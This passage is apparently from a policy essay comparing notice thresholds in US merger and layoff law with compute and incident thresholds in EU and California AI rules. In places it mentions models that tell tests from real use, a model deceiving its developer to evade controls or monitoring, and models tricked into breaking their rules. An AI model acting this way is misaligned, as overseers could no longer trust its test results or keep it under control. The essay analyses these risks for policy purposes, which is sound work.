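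Patients were worse off after the exempt purchases that removed the most competition. According to Wollmann's 2026 summary of *How to Get Away with Merger*, the yearly survival rate fell 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share of patients who went to hospital in a year rose 4 points from 64%. Both measures had been stable before the purchases. Outcomes did not worsen after reportable purchases that had looked equally bad beforehand, presumably because the FTC had removed the harmful parts.

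Wollmann then estimated the effect of requiring companies to report every dialysis merger in those years. In his model, patients choose clinics by distance and quality, owners choose the most profitable level of quality, and the FTC treats formerly exempt deals as it treated reportable ones. The estimated benefit, mostly from added years of life, was about $2.1 billion, while the extra work for the FTC would have cost about $10 million.

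That comparison leaves out what the companies would have spent on filing, which is one of the two reasons for having a threshold. A rough calculation suggests that including this cost wouldn't change the answer. The benefit is about $1 million per clinic when spread over the 2,000 or so exempt purchases, so filing would have to cost a quarter of a clinic's value to cancel the gain.

For dialysis, this answers Stapp. The markets are local, the harm shows in patients' records, and the FTC intervened often enough (about 270 times) for a comparison. It doesn't show that small mergers do the same damage elsewhere, and the evidence from hospitals suggests otherwise. *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement* (Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum, 2023) studied 558 hospital mergers from 2009 to 2016, using government records of who had filed. Prices rose by about 5% on average, but the paper found no evidence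 that unreported mergers raised them more than reported ones. Its estimates are imprecise for mergers between close competitors, where a difference would matter most.

Brand and colleagues suggest that this is because hospitals have large, well-informed customers. A health insurer that expects to pay more after a merger has a reason to call the FTC whether or not the hospitals filed, and state attorneys general may also pass on what they hear. Dialysis patients are less likely to contact the FTC. If this explanation is right, an exemption does the most damage where nobody outside the firm has both the knowledge and a motive to alert regulators. In AI, that describes a model a developer keeps for its own use much better than one it sells to the public.

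### Deals priced just under the line

These deals were small to begin with, but firms can also make a deal small on purpose, which is called structuring. If they do so often, deals should cluster just below the threshold.

To look for a pile-up, researchers sort deals by their distance from the threshold and count them in narrow steps. The counts normally fall smoothly as deals get larger. Suppose the $2 million steps leading up to the threshold contain 41, 40, 39 and 38 deals. The last step below the threshold should then hold about 37, and the first step above it about 36. If the actual counts are 55 and 25, there are 18 more deals than expected just below the threshold and 11 fewer just above it. A count of about 37 would vary by chance by around 6 either way, so an excess of 18 is unlikely to be luck. The usual test, which the economist Justin McCrary published in 2008, fits a smooth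 curve to the counts on each side and checks whether the two curves meet at the threshold.

A failed test doesn't prove that anyone lowered a price to stay under the threshold, because deals can pile up for other reasons, such as people's preference for round numbers. Wollmann's appendix lists 293 deals at exactly $50 million, while none of the nearby steps of $100,000 had more than 10. The simplest test of the 2001 threshold would mostly measure this habit. Deals just above a threshold can also become scarce without any manipulation, if the agencies block some of them, companies never propose them, or buyers look for smaller targets.

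Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, found that deals by US firms from 2001 to 2019 clustered just below the HSR threshold. A preference for round numbers can't explain this, because the threshold has risen almost every year since 2005, usually to a figure that isn't round, and the cluster moved with it. They found no cluster at the following year's threshold, or among hotel and real estate deals, which are exempt at any size. Defoor and Denaeyer, in a master's thesis summarised by Financial Forum, found the same pattern in nearly 10,000 deals from 2004 to 2023. All-cash deals were more than twice as likely as others to fall just below the threshold. The thesis suggests that buyers find cash deals easier to keep quiet because they don't have to issue shares and make the accompanying disclosures.

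These checks don't rule out deterrence, since a shortage of deals just above the threshold would also move with it. The contracts are better evidence of structuring. Deals just below the threshold more often included an earnout, a promise of further payments if the business does well after the sale. The buyer has to estimate what that promise is worth, which leaves room for judgement. If a deal pays $110 million at closing and up to $50 million later, a buyer who values the later payments at $20 million doesn't have to file under the 2026 threshold of $133.9 million, but one who values them at $30 million does.

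Buyers in these deals also paid lower premiums for private companies and gave sellers other benefits that don't count towards the price. They more often kept the target's chief executive, paid for its directors' liability insurance, and agreed to absorb larger losses before claiming damages from the seller. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found that the pattern was more common among competitors in the same state and in concentrated industries. Rivals' share prices rose when such deals between competitors became public, which is consistent with investors expecting weaker competition. In retail, the prices of products that rivals had in common rose afterwards.

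Aggarwal and Baxamusa's results also support the structuring explanation. They found a pile-up of deals just below the threshold among private targets but none among companies listed on the stock market. A listed company has a public share price and shareholders who vote on the sale, so a buyer can't easily agree on a low official price and make up the difference elsewhere. If companies were avoiding deals above the threshold, the pile-up should have appeared among listed targets too. However, the sample of listed targets is much smaller, with only 952 deals within $50 million of the threshold, so a modest pile-up could have gone unnoticed.

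### Deals with no published price

Studies of whether mergers pile up just below a reporting threshold depend on knowing what the buyer paid, which companies often don't disclose. Wollmann found in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers* (2023) that 59.7% of about 123,000 American mergers from 1994 to 2011 had no published value. Economists had usually left these mergers out, assuming they were too small to matter.

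Wollmann argues that many of the companies deliberately kept their terms private. Announcing them might draw the antitrust agencies' attention to an exempt deal, whereas the agencies already know about a deal that has been filed. If this affects behaviour, deals without a published value should have become more common after 2001, and they did, by nearly 50% relative to deals with a published value. Among the deals without one, mergers between competitors also increased relative to other mergers, as they had among newly exempt deals.

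He worked out some of the missing prices from company accounts. Listed American firms must report the total cash they spend on acquisitions each year, even if they never announced the individual deals. If a firm spent $60 million on two purchases and published a price of $25 million for one, the other cost $35 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million, so most of these deals would have needed a filing under the law as first written. From the 2001 change to 2011, exempt mergers between competitors involved about $273 billion of sales in deals with a published price and, by his estimate, another $385 billion in deals without one. For the second figure, he assumed that the recovered prices are typical of all the missing ones.

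A different law gives a cleaner test of the motive. It requires a listed company to promptly tell investors about a purchase worth at least 10% of the buyer's assets. *A New Era of Midnight Mergers* (Barrios and Wollmann, 2022) compares HSR-exempt deals just above and below that threshold. Just above it, public reports became much more common and the share of deals between competitors dropped by 11%. Among deals already reported under HSR, public reports increased in the same way, but the share between competitors didn't drop. Firms seem to avoid publicity for a deal with a rival when the government would first learn of the deal that way.

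### Unreported mergers without manipulation

Aggarwal and Baxamusa used the listed companies, where manipulation is unlikely, to isolate the effect of an exemption. Their closest comparison covers mergers from 2001 to 2019 within $10 million of the threshold, with 104 below it and 97 above. After the unreported mergers, the combined firms spent less on research and equipment and obtained fewer patents than firms did after reported ones. The buyers' competitors also cut back, and the competitors' share prices rose on news of the mergers. A merger that only made the buyer more efficient should have hurt its competitors, so Aggarwal and Baxamusa conclude that the unreported mergers weakened competition.

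It is less clear why reporting made such a difference. The agencies investigated only about 8% of the deals within $50 million above the line in 2020, and few companies seem to have given up on a deal to avoid filing, since there is no gap above the line. Aggarwal and Baxamusa propose that firms that have filed once expect the agencies to keep watching them. As evidence, they report that investment fell after a buyer's unreported mergers from before its first reported one, relative to its later unreported mergers. Their explanation is plausible, but the closest comparison uses only 201 deals, and companies that have been through a review may differ from others in ways the study can't measure.

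*The Hart‑Scott‑Rodino Act at Fifty* (2026) reports that the 2001 change also led to more purchases within the same industry and more buyers making one acquisition after another, especially in services. Each deal in such a series can be small without any manipulation. Whether the series triggers a notice requirement depends on which deals the law adds together.

### What the laws add together

At a site with 600 full-time workers, WARN's 33% threshold is 198 people, so a layoff of 190 is exempt and a layoff of 200 is not. Laying off the extra ten can make the employer liable for up to 60 days' pay to each of the 200, which gives it a reason to stop at 190. Stopping there may not avoid the notice duty if the 190 make up a whole department or production line, because the law treats shutting down an operating unit as a plant closing, and the threshold for a closing is 50.

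Suppose the employer lays off 190 workers on 1 March and another 20 on 1 May. Neither layoff reaches 198, but the 90-day aggregation rule combines them into 210. Unless the employer can show that the layoffs had separate causes and that it wasn't trying to evade the law, it owed notice to all 210 people, including the 190 who have already gone. For this reason, under the Department of Labor's regulations, employers should look 90 days back and 90 days ahead before each layoff.

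The rule counts layoffs together only within 90 days, so an employer that waits can lay off many workers without notice. If it lays off 190 of a site's 600 workers, 410 remain and the threshold falls to 136. Just over 90 days later it can lay off 135 more, leaving 275, and just over 90 days after that it can lay off another 90. In about six months, 415 workers have lost their jobs, and none had a right to notice under federal law as long as no layoff shut down a whole unit. An employer in a hurry can't do this, because each layoff must be smaller than the last and come more than 90 days after it.

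Under the single-site rule, the law adds job cuts together only within one site. The regulations treat neighbouring buildings, such as those on a campus or across the street from each other, as one site. Buildings further apart count as one only if they are reasonably close, serve the same purpose and share staff and equipment, as when a firm rotates the same workers among several warehouses. Workers who travel for their job, such as bus drivers, are counted at the base they report to. Other locations count separately, so the state office that helps laid-off workers may get no advance notice when a chain cuts jobs at all its shops.

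Counting job losses by site makes some sense, because losing 200 jobs hurts a town more when they are all there than when they are spread evenly across 20 towns. But it makes no difference to a laid-off worker how many colleagues elsewhere were laid off or kept on.

HSR adds up a buyer's purchases of the same company. A buyer that already holds $60 million of a firm's shares and wants another $80 million worth has to count $140 million, which is above the threshold, although each purchase alone is below it. This prevents a buyer from avoiding a filing by acquiring one company in stages. But HSR doesn't add together purchases of different companies, so a chain can buy ten competing clinics from ten owners for $10 million each and never file. If the FTC finds out about the purchases, it can still challenge the whole series under ordinary merger law, as it did in 2023 when it sued over a series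 of anaesthesiology practice acquisitions.

HSR also has a general rule against avoidance, under which the agencies may disregard a transaction or other device that companies use to escape filing and apply the law to the substance of the deal. Suppose a target worth $150 million borrows $30 million and pays it to its owners just before the sale, so that the buyer pays only $120 million. If the only purpose was to get under the $133.9 million threshold, the companies should have filed.

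Under WARN, an employer with several layoffs inside 90 days has to prove that they were unrelated. But under HSR, the government has to show why the companies acted as they did, and it must first learn of a deal that nobody reported. HSR's ban on avoidance was in force throughout the years in which Kepler, Naiker and Stewart found their pile-up of deals just below the threshold. The pile-up can't be used to identify the culprits either, because in the example of 55 deals where 37 were expected, the totals don't show which 18 are the extra ones.

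Wollmann saw no pile-up of dialysis deals just below the threshold, but he noticed about 20 deals in which one large chain sold a single clinic to another, and these removed an unusually large amount of competition. That fits the economist Fiona Scott Morton's remark that avoidance is hard for the FTC to spot and profitable for firms that get away with it, though 20 deals are too few to show that these firms were avoiding notice.

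### What to measure, and how to keep it current

A good measure of size must track harm and be hard for firms to change. Deal value tracks harm poorly where markets are local, and private companies can change it too easily. Job losses are harder to disguise because laid-off workers file for unemployment benefits, but an employer can still choose how many people to lay off at once. Measures closer to the harm, such as market share, are harder to apply because companies and officials can argue for months over how to define the market. Anyone can compare a deal's price with a $133.9 million threshold.

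Lawmakers can avoid some of this trade-off by setting more than one threshold. Wollmann has suggested separate thresholds for different industries, or leaving small deals to the states, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he then worked. Some states now require notice of smaller health-care deals, and Washington, California and Colorado have broader reporting laws. Scott Morton has proposed a short form for small deals, which would reduce the filing costs that justified exempting them. AI developers could likewise be required to submit a few lines about every training run above a low threshold. This would take little work, and the regulator could ask for more when it had a reason.

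Requiring a firm to meet several tests before it must report can also leave gaps. For deals up to $535.5 million, HSR includes a test of company size. A start-up whose value lies in its patents or software may have too few sales or assets on its books to meet that test, so a buyer could pay $500 million for it without filing. In 2020 the FTC ordered the five largest American technology companies to list their past acquisitions. According to Barrios and Wollmann, it found that some of the unreported deals would have exceeded the reporting threshold if the law had counted debt and deferred payments as part of the price.

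California's SB 53 uses a revenue test to decide which developers are large, which is harder to get around. The test includes affiliates' revenue, so moving the AI business into a subsidiary wouldn't avoid the threshold. Revenue also appears in the accounts that companies prepare for investors and tax authorities. However, revenue is a poor measure of danger, since a well-funded company can train a very capable model before it has sold much.

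A threshold's effect can also change when lawmakers leave it alone. HSR's original $15 million threshold was never adjusted for inflation, so it caught smaller deals in real terms each year until Congress more than tripled it in 2001. Since 2005 the threshold has grown with the national economy, which avoids sudden jumps but raises it faster than prices. It is now 2.7 times its 2001 level, while consumer prices have not quite doubled, so the law exempts larger deals in real terms than it did just after the 2001 change. WARN's thresholds count people and need no adjustment for inflation. A fixed threshold in computing power has the opposite problem from a fixed dollar threshold, because it exempts more capable models as developers learn to get the same ability from less computation.

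An index should track whatever makes the event harmful, and neither inflation nor economic growth has much to do with how many clinics a town has. If no index fits, the law can let an agency change the threshold and require it to review the threshold by a set date. That leaves room for lobbying, but a threshold that only Congress can change may stay the same for decades, as the $15 million one did.

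AI laws also have to specify which incidents to add together. The state laws judge catastrophic risk by what a single incident could do, so none of six $200 million thefts carried out with the same model would reach the $1 billion threshold, though together they would total $1.2 billion. Under a rule like WARN's, the developer would have to add up incidents over a set period unless it could show that they had separate causes.

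## Computing thresholds for training runs

The only AI reporting duty triggered by a numerical threshold is in the EU, where a developer must notify the Commission when training a model will take more than 10^25 FLOP. The American states use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to determine which companies the law covers, but it doesn't oblige those companies to report a run. Either threshold could fail the way the merger threshold did after 2001, by exempting harmful events because they are small or by giving firms a reason to keep an event just small enough to avoid reporting.

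### Why lawmakers chose computing power

An advance-notice law has to use a measure that the firm knows before the event. Developers know roughly how much computation a planned training run will take, but nobody knows for certain what the model will be able to do.

The calculation is also simple. For a common type of language model, the total is about 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (the fragments of text the model trains on). The European Commission published this formula with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a non-binding interpretation of the AI Act. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of training text takes 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^25 FLOP. One model in the Commission's examples had 3.8 billion weights and took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Another had only 600 million weights but took 1.3 × 10^23,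 because its developer used about eleven times as much text.

A large run is also hard to hide. A developer needs about 33,000 chips for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 35% of that speed. The chip supplier and the electricity company would notice an installation of that size, even if neither knew what it was for. A run at the EU's threshold would be less conspicuous, since it would need only 3,300 of the same chips for 100 days.

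The Commission considered it unworkable to list the abilities that make a model general-purpose, and it calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" but the most suitable one for now. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested before SB 53, similarly describes thresholds in general as imperfect but often necessary. It advises lawmakers to plan for replacing the measure itself as well as the numerical threshold.

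The best evidence against using training compute as a measure comes from the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It concludes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, and from letting models use more computing power when they answer, though larger initial runs still help. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis of SB 53 gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models were below 10^26 FLOP at the time. Tests by a US government centre found them far easier to hijack or trick into breaking their rules than similar American models. This example is weaker than it looks because it concerns safeguards, which a developer can neglect at any scale without any measure of size detecting it.

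The objection about progress is a good reason not to treat 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP as the point where danger begins. It matters less if the threshold only determines who must file a notice, as the price of a deal does under HSR. An unnecessary notice means some extra paperwork for a developer, while a missing one can leave the regulator unaware of the model, so leaving out a model that should be reported is the worse error.

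### What a developer must tell the Commission, and when

Under the guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computation before it starts the main training run. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, it must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks at most. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking its actual and planned computation, even after release, because later training can push the total over the threshold. For example, a developer that planned for 8 × 10^24 FLOP and decides months later to add 4 × 10^24 of further training has at most two weeks to notify the Commission from when it knows that the total will reach 1.2 × 10^25.

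The notice is short. It gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer arrived at it. The European Commission receives these notices through a secure platform called EU SEND.

A developer can argue in the notice that its model should not count as a systemic-risk model, despite its size. The developer has the burden of proof and should supply test results, or forecasts of them if training hasn't finished. The Commission then considers whether the model matches the most advanced ones available at the time. A developer that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, when the leading ones have used 20 times as much, would have a reasonable case. It can't rely on safety measures to make that case, since in the Commission's view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that its developer must keep assessing.

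Contesting the classification doesn't suspend the developer's duties. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, it must first let the developer respond to a draft decision. If it accepts the argument, the extra duties end, but the developer has to notify again when the facts change substantially. HSR has no comparable procedure. Merging companies whose deal meets the tests and fits no exemption must file, even if they are sure the deal is harmless.

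If a developer fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can also classify the model itself and fine the developer. It can designate a model below the threshold based on tested capabilities, number of users or access to tools, according to a European Commission page of questions and answers. A model's autonomy can also be decisive, according to another Commission page. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

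Officials can designate a small model only if they have heard of it, and the American agencies' power to sue over small mergers has the same weakness. The power to designate is most useful for models on public sale, which anyone can test.

### How many models are over the lines, and who has notified

Outside counts give a rough idea of how many models reach each threshold. As of July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models trained with 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose, and another 126 possible ones. In April 2026, the compliance website Tech Jacks Solutions attributed to Epoch AI a count of twelve models at 10^25 FLOP. This second-hand figure is probably low, since developers seldom publish how much compute they used.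 The Carnegie Endowment analysis of October 2025 cited outside estimates that only a few models had reached 10^26 FLOP, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and predicted that other major developers would soon reach it too.

Even if the true number above 10^25 is several times higher than twelve, the Commission would have little to read compared with the 1,637 mergers that American companies reported in 2020. Concern about overwhelming officials helped to justify the merger threshold, but it is not a strong reason to keep the EU's threshold where it is.

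It is harder to establish how many developers have notified. The European Commission reports that its AI Office has received information from developers and held technical discussions with them, but gives no number of notifications or contests. According to Bertuzzi (2026), an official said in March 2026 that larger providers had been hesitant to share information. The Commission could not fine anyone until its powers began on 2 August, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. The Office therefore has some list of these developers, though it could have compiled the list from public estimates instead of notices.

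The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and compliance with that duty gives a hint about compliance with notices of training runs. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an independent count, the AI Accountability Lab found 39 summaries and thought that 20 were missing, which would be a compliance rate of 66%. That is well above the 36% that GAO found for WARN, but the lab calls its analysis preliminary. The summaries are also public, so a developer that skips one can expect somebody to notice. A missing notice of a training run is much less visible because those notices are confidential.

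Any future count should also allow for a transition period. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so some models above the threshold may not need a notice yet.

### How capable models end up below a line

A model can fall below a threshold without anyone trying to avoid it, most simply because algorithms improve. Suppose a certain level of ability takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP today and the requirement halves every year. After one year, the same ability takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is under the American threshold. After four years, it takes 7.5 × 10^24, which is under the European one too. Inflation had the opposite effect on the fixed merger threshold before 2001, bringing in deals of smaller and smaller real value.

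As training budgets grow, more companies can afford a run above 10^25 floating-point operations, so a threshold fixed at that level can cover more and more ordinary models. It can also miss some dangerous ones.

Developers can also use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model learns much of what the large one can do with a fraction of the computation. Under the European Commission guidelines, the developer doesn't have to count the computation used to train the large model. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP and the small one 8 × 10^24, only the large one needs a notice. This gap is minor when one company makes both models, since the Commission already knows about the large model and its developer, but it is larger when a company distills a competitor's model, since the Commission may not know about that company.

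After the initial training run, engineers may fine-tune a model on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. These steps can add a lot of ability with little computation, so even a legal threshold that counts every operation can understate what the model can do.

The computing total for a training run excludes the computing power that the model later uses to answer questions. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers now let models write out intermediate steps before answering, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model given ten hours per problem instead of ten minutes may solve problems it couldn't before, but its training total stays the same. A notice that a developer sends before training can't reflect this, since customers may decide how long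 the model runs.

### Splitting and shrinking a run

A developer might deliberately stay below a compute threshold by splitting training into stages. Suppose it uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for initial training and 5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning. Neither stage reaches the American threshold of 10^26, but together they come to 1.1 × 10^26. The model exceeds the threshold only if the law adds the stages together.

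The Carnegie Endowment analysis confirms that SB 53's compute total includes initial training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU guidelines treat everything the developer does to a model after the main run as part of the same model, including work another firm does on its behalf. Under either set of rules, a developer can't avoid the threshold by waiting four months between stages. Both are stricter in this respect than WARN, which adds up layoffs only within 90 days.

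The two differ in how much detail they give:

| Computation | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Initial training | Counted | Counted |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data with a model | Not mentioned | Counted, including data that the developer discards |
| Training of other models whose weights go into the new one | Not mentioned | Counted |
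| Training of a larger model that the new one learns from | Not mentioned | Not counted |
| Safety tests and failed experiments | Not mentioned | Not counted |

Under the rule on discarded data, a developer that has a model write 100 solutions and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100. But computation used to generate publicly available data doesn't count, so a developer could in principle leave it out by publishing the data. Few companies would want to, because competitors could then use the data.

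Neither law lets a developer reduce the total by changing the type of arithmetic. SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", as quoted in Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025), and the Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision.

Deciding what to do is harder when two companies share the work. In the EU, a company that modifies somebody else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if it uses more than a third of the computation that the original took. If a second company did the reinforcement learning in the example above, it would have used 83% of the original amount, so it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model and have to notify the Commission. Neither would happen if it used 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 25%. A company that can't find out or estimate the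 original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 when the original is a systemic-risk model, so not knowing the figure gives it no advantage.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The one-third rule spares the many firms that make small adjustments, but it also leaves a gap. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated one adds 2.9 × 10^24, the total is 1.19 × 10^25. Neither would normally owe a notice, because the first company stayed below the 10^25 threshold and the second used less than a third of the first company's compute. HSR has a similar gap when a chain buys many small competitors from different owners.

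California has no one-third rule. SB 53 counts the computing power used in the original training run plus any the developer uses to modify an earlier model. Read literally, this could make a firm a frontier developer if it slightly modifies another company's very large model, which lawmakers probably didn't intend.

Developers also have some leeway in their estimates, because the Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP and sends no notice may actually use up to 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Buyers of private companies have similar freedom when they value an earnout. However, a developer must record its assumptions, so an investigator could later check whether it had chosen a suspiciously low figure for chip utilization.

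Outsiders would struggle to detect any of this. The test for clustering among mergers relied on thousands of deals with known prices. There may be only a few dozen models near either AI threshold, and outside estimates of their compute can be wrong by a factor of two, so outsiders could not detect a cluster at 9.5 × 10^25.

How often developers will stop just below the threshold to avoid reporting is uncertain. A developer that stops at 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 1.05 × 10^26 gives up about a tenth of its computation and probably little of the model's ability. But the leading companies compete to train the best model and plan runs far above the threshold, so they have little reason to stop below it. Avoidance is more likely among smaller developers, for whom one run could bring many new duties. In California, however, most of those duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500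 million, which gives smaller developers much less reason to avoid the threshold.

### Other ways to draw the line

The revenue test in SB 53 is hard to get around, but it is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with a very capable model and few customers has to report incidents, but it does not have to send summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

Research and development spending would be a more relevant measure than computing. Michigan's House Bill 4668 would drop the computing threshold and cover any company that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. A spending test could cover a developer that reaches a high level of ability through clever methods, including distillation, as long as the work was expensive. But someone would have to divide a company's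 costs among its models, and salaries, chips and failed experiments don't belong neatly to one model, so firms would have as much latitude as buyers have in valuing an earnout.

Dollar thresholds for AI also have the unusual problem of exempting larger training runs as computation gets cheaper. If the price of computation halves every two years, a run that just meets a $5 million threshold today will cost $2.5 million in two years, and the law will no longer cover it. Indexing the threshold to inflation or economic growth, as Congress did for mergers, would make this worse by raising the threshold while the cost of training the same model fell.

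Tested capability is the measure closest to the harm but, like market share in merger law, it is hard to apply. A developer can't test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a law based on test results alone would provide no notice before training. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a test can also miss a dangerous ability.

In the EU, computation triggers the notice, and evidence about capability can take a model out of the category or bring a smaller one in. American agencies handle mergers in a similar way. This seems the best available design, though it depends on officials who can judge the evidence. If many more models cross 10^25 FLOP and their developers all contest the classification, the Commission will spend much of its time on models that are no longer remarkable.

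The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the 10^25 FLOP threshold, and add other tests, without a new law. The Commission has already raised a related threshold, the one for classing a model as general-purpose. Its spring 2025 draft set that figure at 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. By July it was 10^23, because some of the models behind the draft figure came from academic and non-profit researchers and the Commission decided that they were unrepresentative. That tenfold increase took a few months, whereas Congress took almost 25 years to change the $15 million threshold for merger notices.

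California's threshold is harder to change because the legislature has to make any change, though the state's Department of Technology will report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions still fit. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists which companies to cover among the choices California faces at the start. New York and Illinois would have to amend their own laws, so a change in California alone would leave it with a different threshold from the other two.

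A law could also set a threshold that adjusts itself, such as a tenth of the computation used in the largest known run. If that run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise as developers trained bigger models. The number of notices would probably stay fairly steady, much as indexing has limited merger filings. But a model that could help someone carry out a cyberattack does not become less dangerous because larger models exist. A rising threshold would exempt new models with the same ability, just when more companies could afford to build them. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, and no U.S. law requires developers to tell them.

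## Triggers that call for judgement: excuses for short notice and the definition of an incident

A developer can calculate in advance whether a training run will take more than 10^26 FLOP, but it needs judgement to decide whether a model used "deceptive techniques" against it, which is part of California's test for a critical safety incident. WARN and HSR mostly avoid triggers that call for judgement. The main exception is WARN's rules on short notice, which let an employer argue that it could not have given 60 days' warning. Courts have interpreted those rules for more than three decades.

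### When an employer may give less than 60 days' notice

Congress allowed shorter notice on three grounds:

- *Faltering company.* When notice fell due, the employer was trying to raise money or win business that would have let it avoid or postpone the closing, and it reasonably believed that giving notice would have ruined its chances. This covers plant closings but not mass layoffs.
- *Unforeseeable business circumstances.* The employer could not reasonably have foreseen the cause 60 days ahead. The Department of Labor's examples include a major customer suddenly cancelling a contract and a government order to close without warning.
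- *Natural disaster.* The closing or layoff is the direct result of a flood, an earthquake, a drought or something similar.

The employer has to prove that its excuse applies. That seems right, since the employer holds the forecasts, board papers and letters from lenders that would settle the question.

Two appeals about unforeseeable circumstances came out differently. In one, *Roquet v. Arthur Andersen* (2005), former staff sued the accounting firm that had audited Enron. The Justice Department indicted Andersen in March 2002 over the shredding of Enron documents. Clients left, and in April the firm began dismissing thousands of people. The court had to decide what Andersen could have foreseen in February, when notice would have been due. The shredding was already public by then, but two of the three judges accepted that the firm could still reasonably hope to avoid indictment. The third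 dissented.

In June 2009 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) seized products from Caraco Pharmaceutical Laboratories, a generic drug maker in Michigan, and Caraco laid off much of its workforce soon afterwards. The FDA had criticised the company's manufacturing in earlier inspections and had sent it a formal warning letter. In *Calloway v. Caraco* (2015), the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that the company could have foreseen the seizure, and Caraco lost.

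Both firms knew they were in trouble with the government, so knowing about a danger isn't enough to require notice. Several appeals courts now hold that the duty begins when the layoff becomes more likely than not. The Third Circuit adopted this test in 2017 in a case about Eclipse Aviation, a maker of small jets that closed after a planned rescue fell through. The judges worried that a lower threshold would make struggling firms announce closings that might never happen, and that the announcements could drive away lenders and customers.

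The other two grounds are narrower. APA Transport, a New Jersey trucking company, failed to meet the faltering-company conditions in 2008. In *Easom v. US Well Services* (2022), an appeals court held that the Covid-19 pandemic was not a natural disaster under WARN. Employers that closed suddenly in March 2020 therefore needed a different excuse, usually unforeseeable circumstances.

None of these excuses normally lets an employer stay silent. The employer must still give as much notice as is practicable and briefly explain in it why the notice is late. If a flood causes the layoffs, the notice may come after them. Darby Lumber, a Montana sawmill company, lost its defences in *Childress v. Darby Lumber* (2004) because its notice did not include the explanation. This duty to give late notice is the closest that either WARN or HSR comes to requiring a report of an unplanned event. The firm has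 to report promptly and commit itself to a reason, which workers can later challenge in court.

### What California counts as an incident

Under WARN, numerical thresholds determine whether an employer owes notice, and judgement mostly affects how late the notice can be. Under SB 53, judgement determines whether a developer owes California an incident report at all, because only an event that fits the definition of a "critical safety incident" requires one. The burden of proof probably differs too. An employer must prove its excuse for short notice, but California's Attorney General would presumably have to prove that an event met the definition, mostly from the developer's own records.

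The definition covers four kinds of event.

| Event | Harm that must already have occurred | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without permission | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | The risk was foreseeable, and the model helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control |
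| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | None |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | None | It happened outside a test designed to elicit the behavior, and it shows "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

Only the last kind can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of a developer's strongest model, the developer owes no incident report until someone dies or is injured as a result, and by then it may be unable to connect the injury to the theft. A model that escapes control and steals $900 million also falls outside the definition, unless it deceived its developer in the way the last row describes.

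The word "foreseeable" creates another gap. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable one, so on a literal reading the second row leaves out any kind of disaster that nobody had foreseen, which is probably the kind officials would most want to hear about. A court might well resist this reading, but WARN avoids the problem because an employer that is taken by surprise still has to report, though it may do so late.

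The narrow definition also fits poorly with the reasons the California Legislature gave for it. The Legislature found that prompt reports keep authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". It also described incident reporting as a way to monitor AI's effects after deployment, which may explain why three of the four kinds of incident depend on injury or damage. Yet lawmakers anticipated incidents inside the company, because they required the report to state whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

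### The Hugging Face break-in

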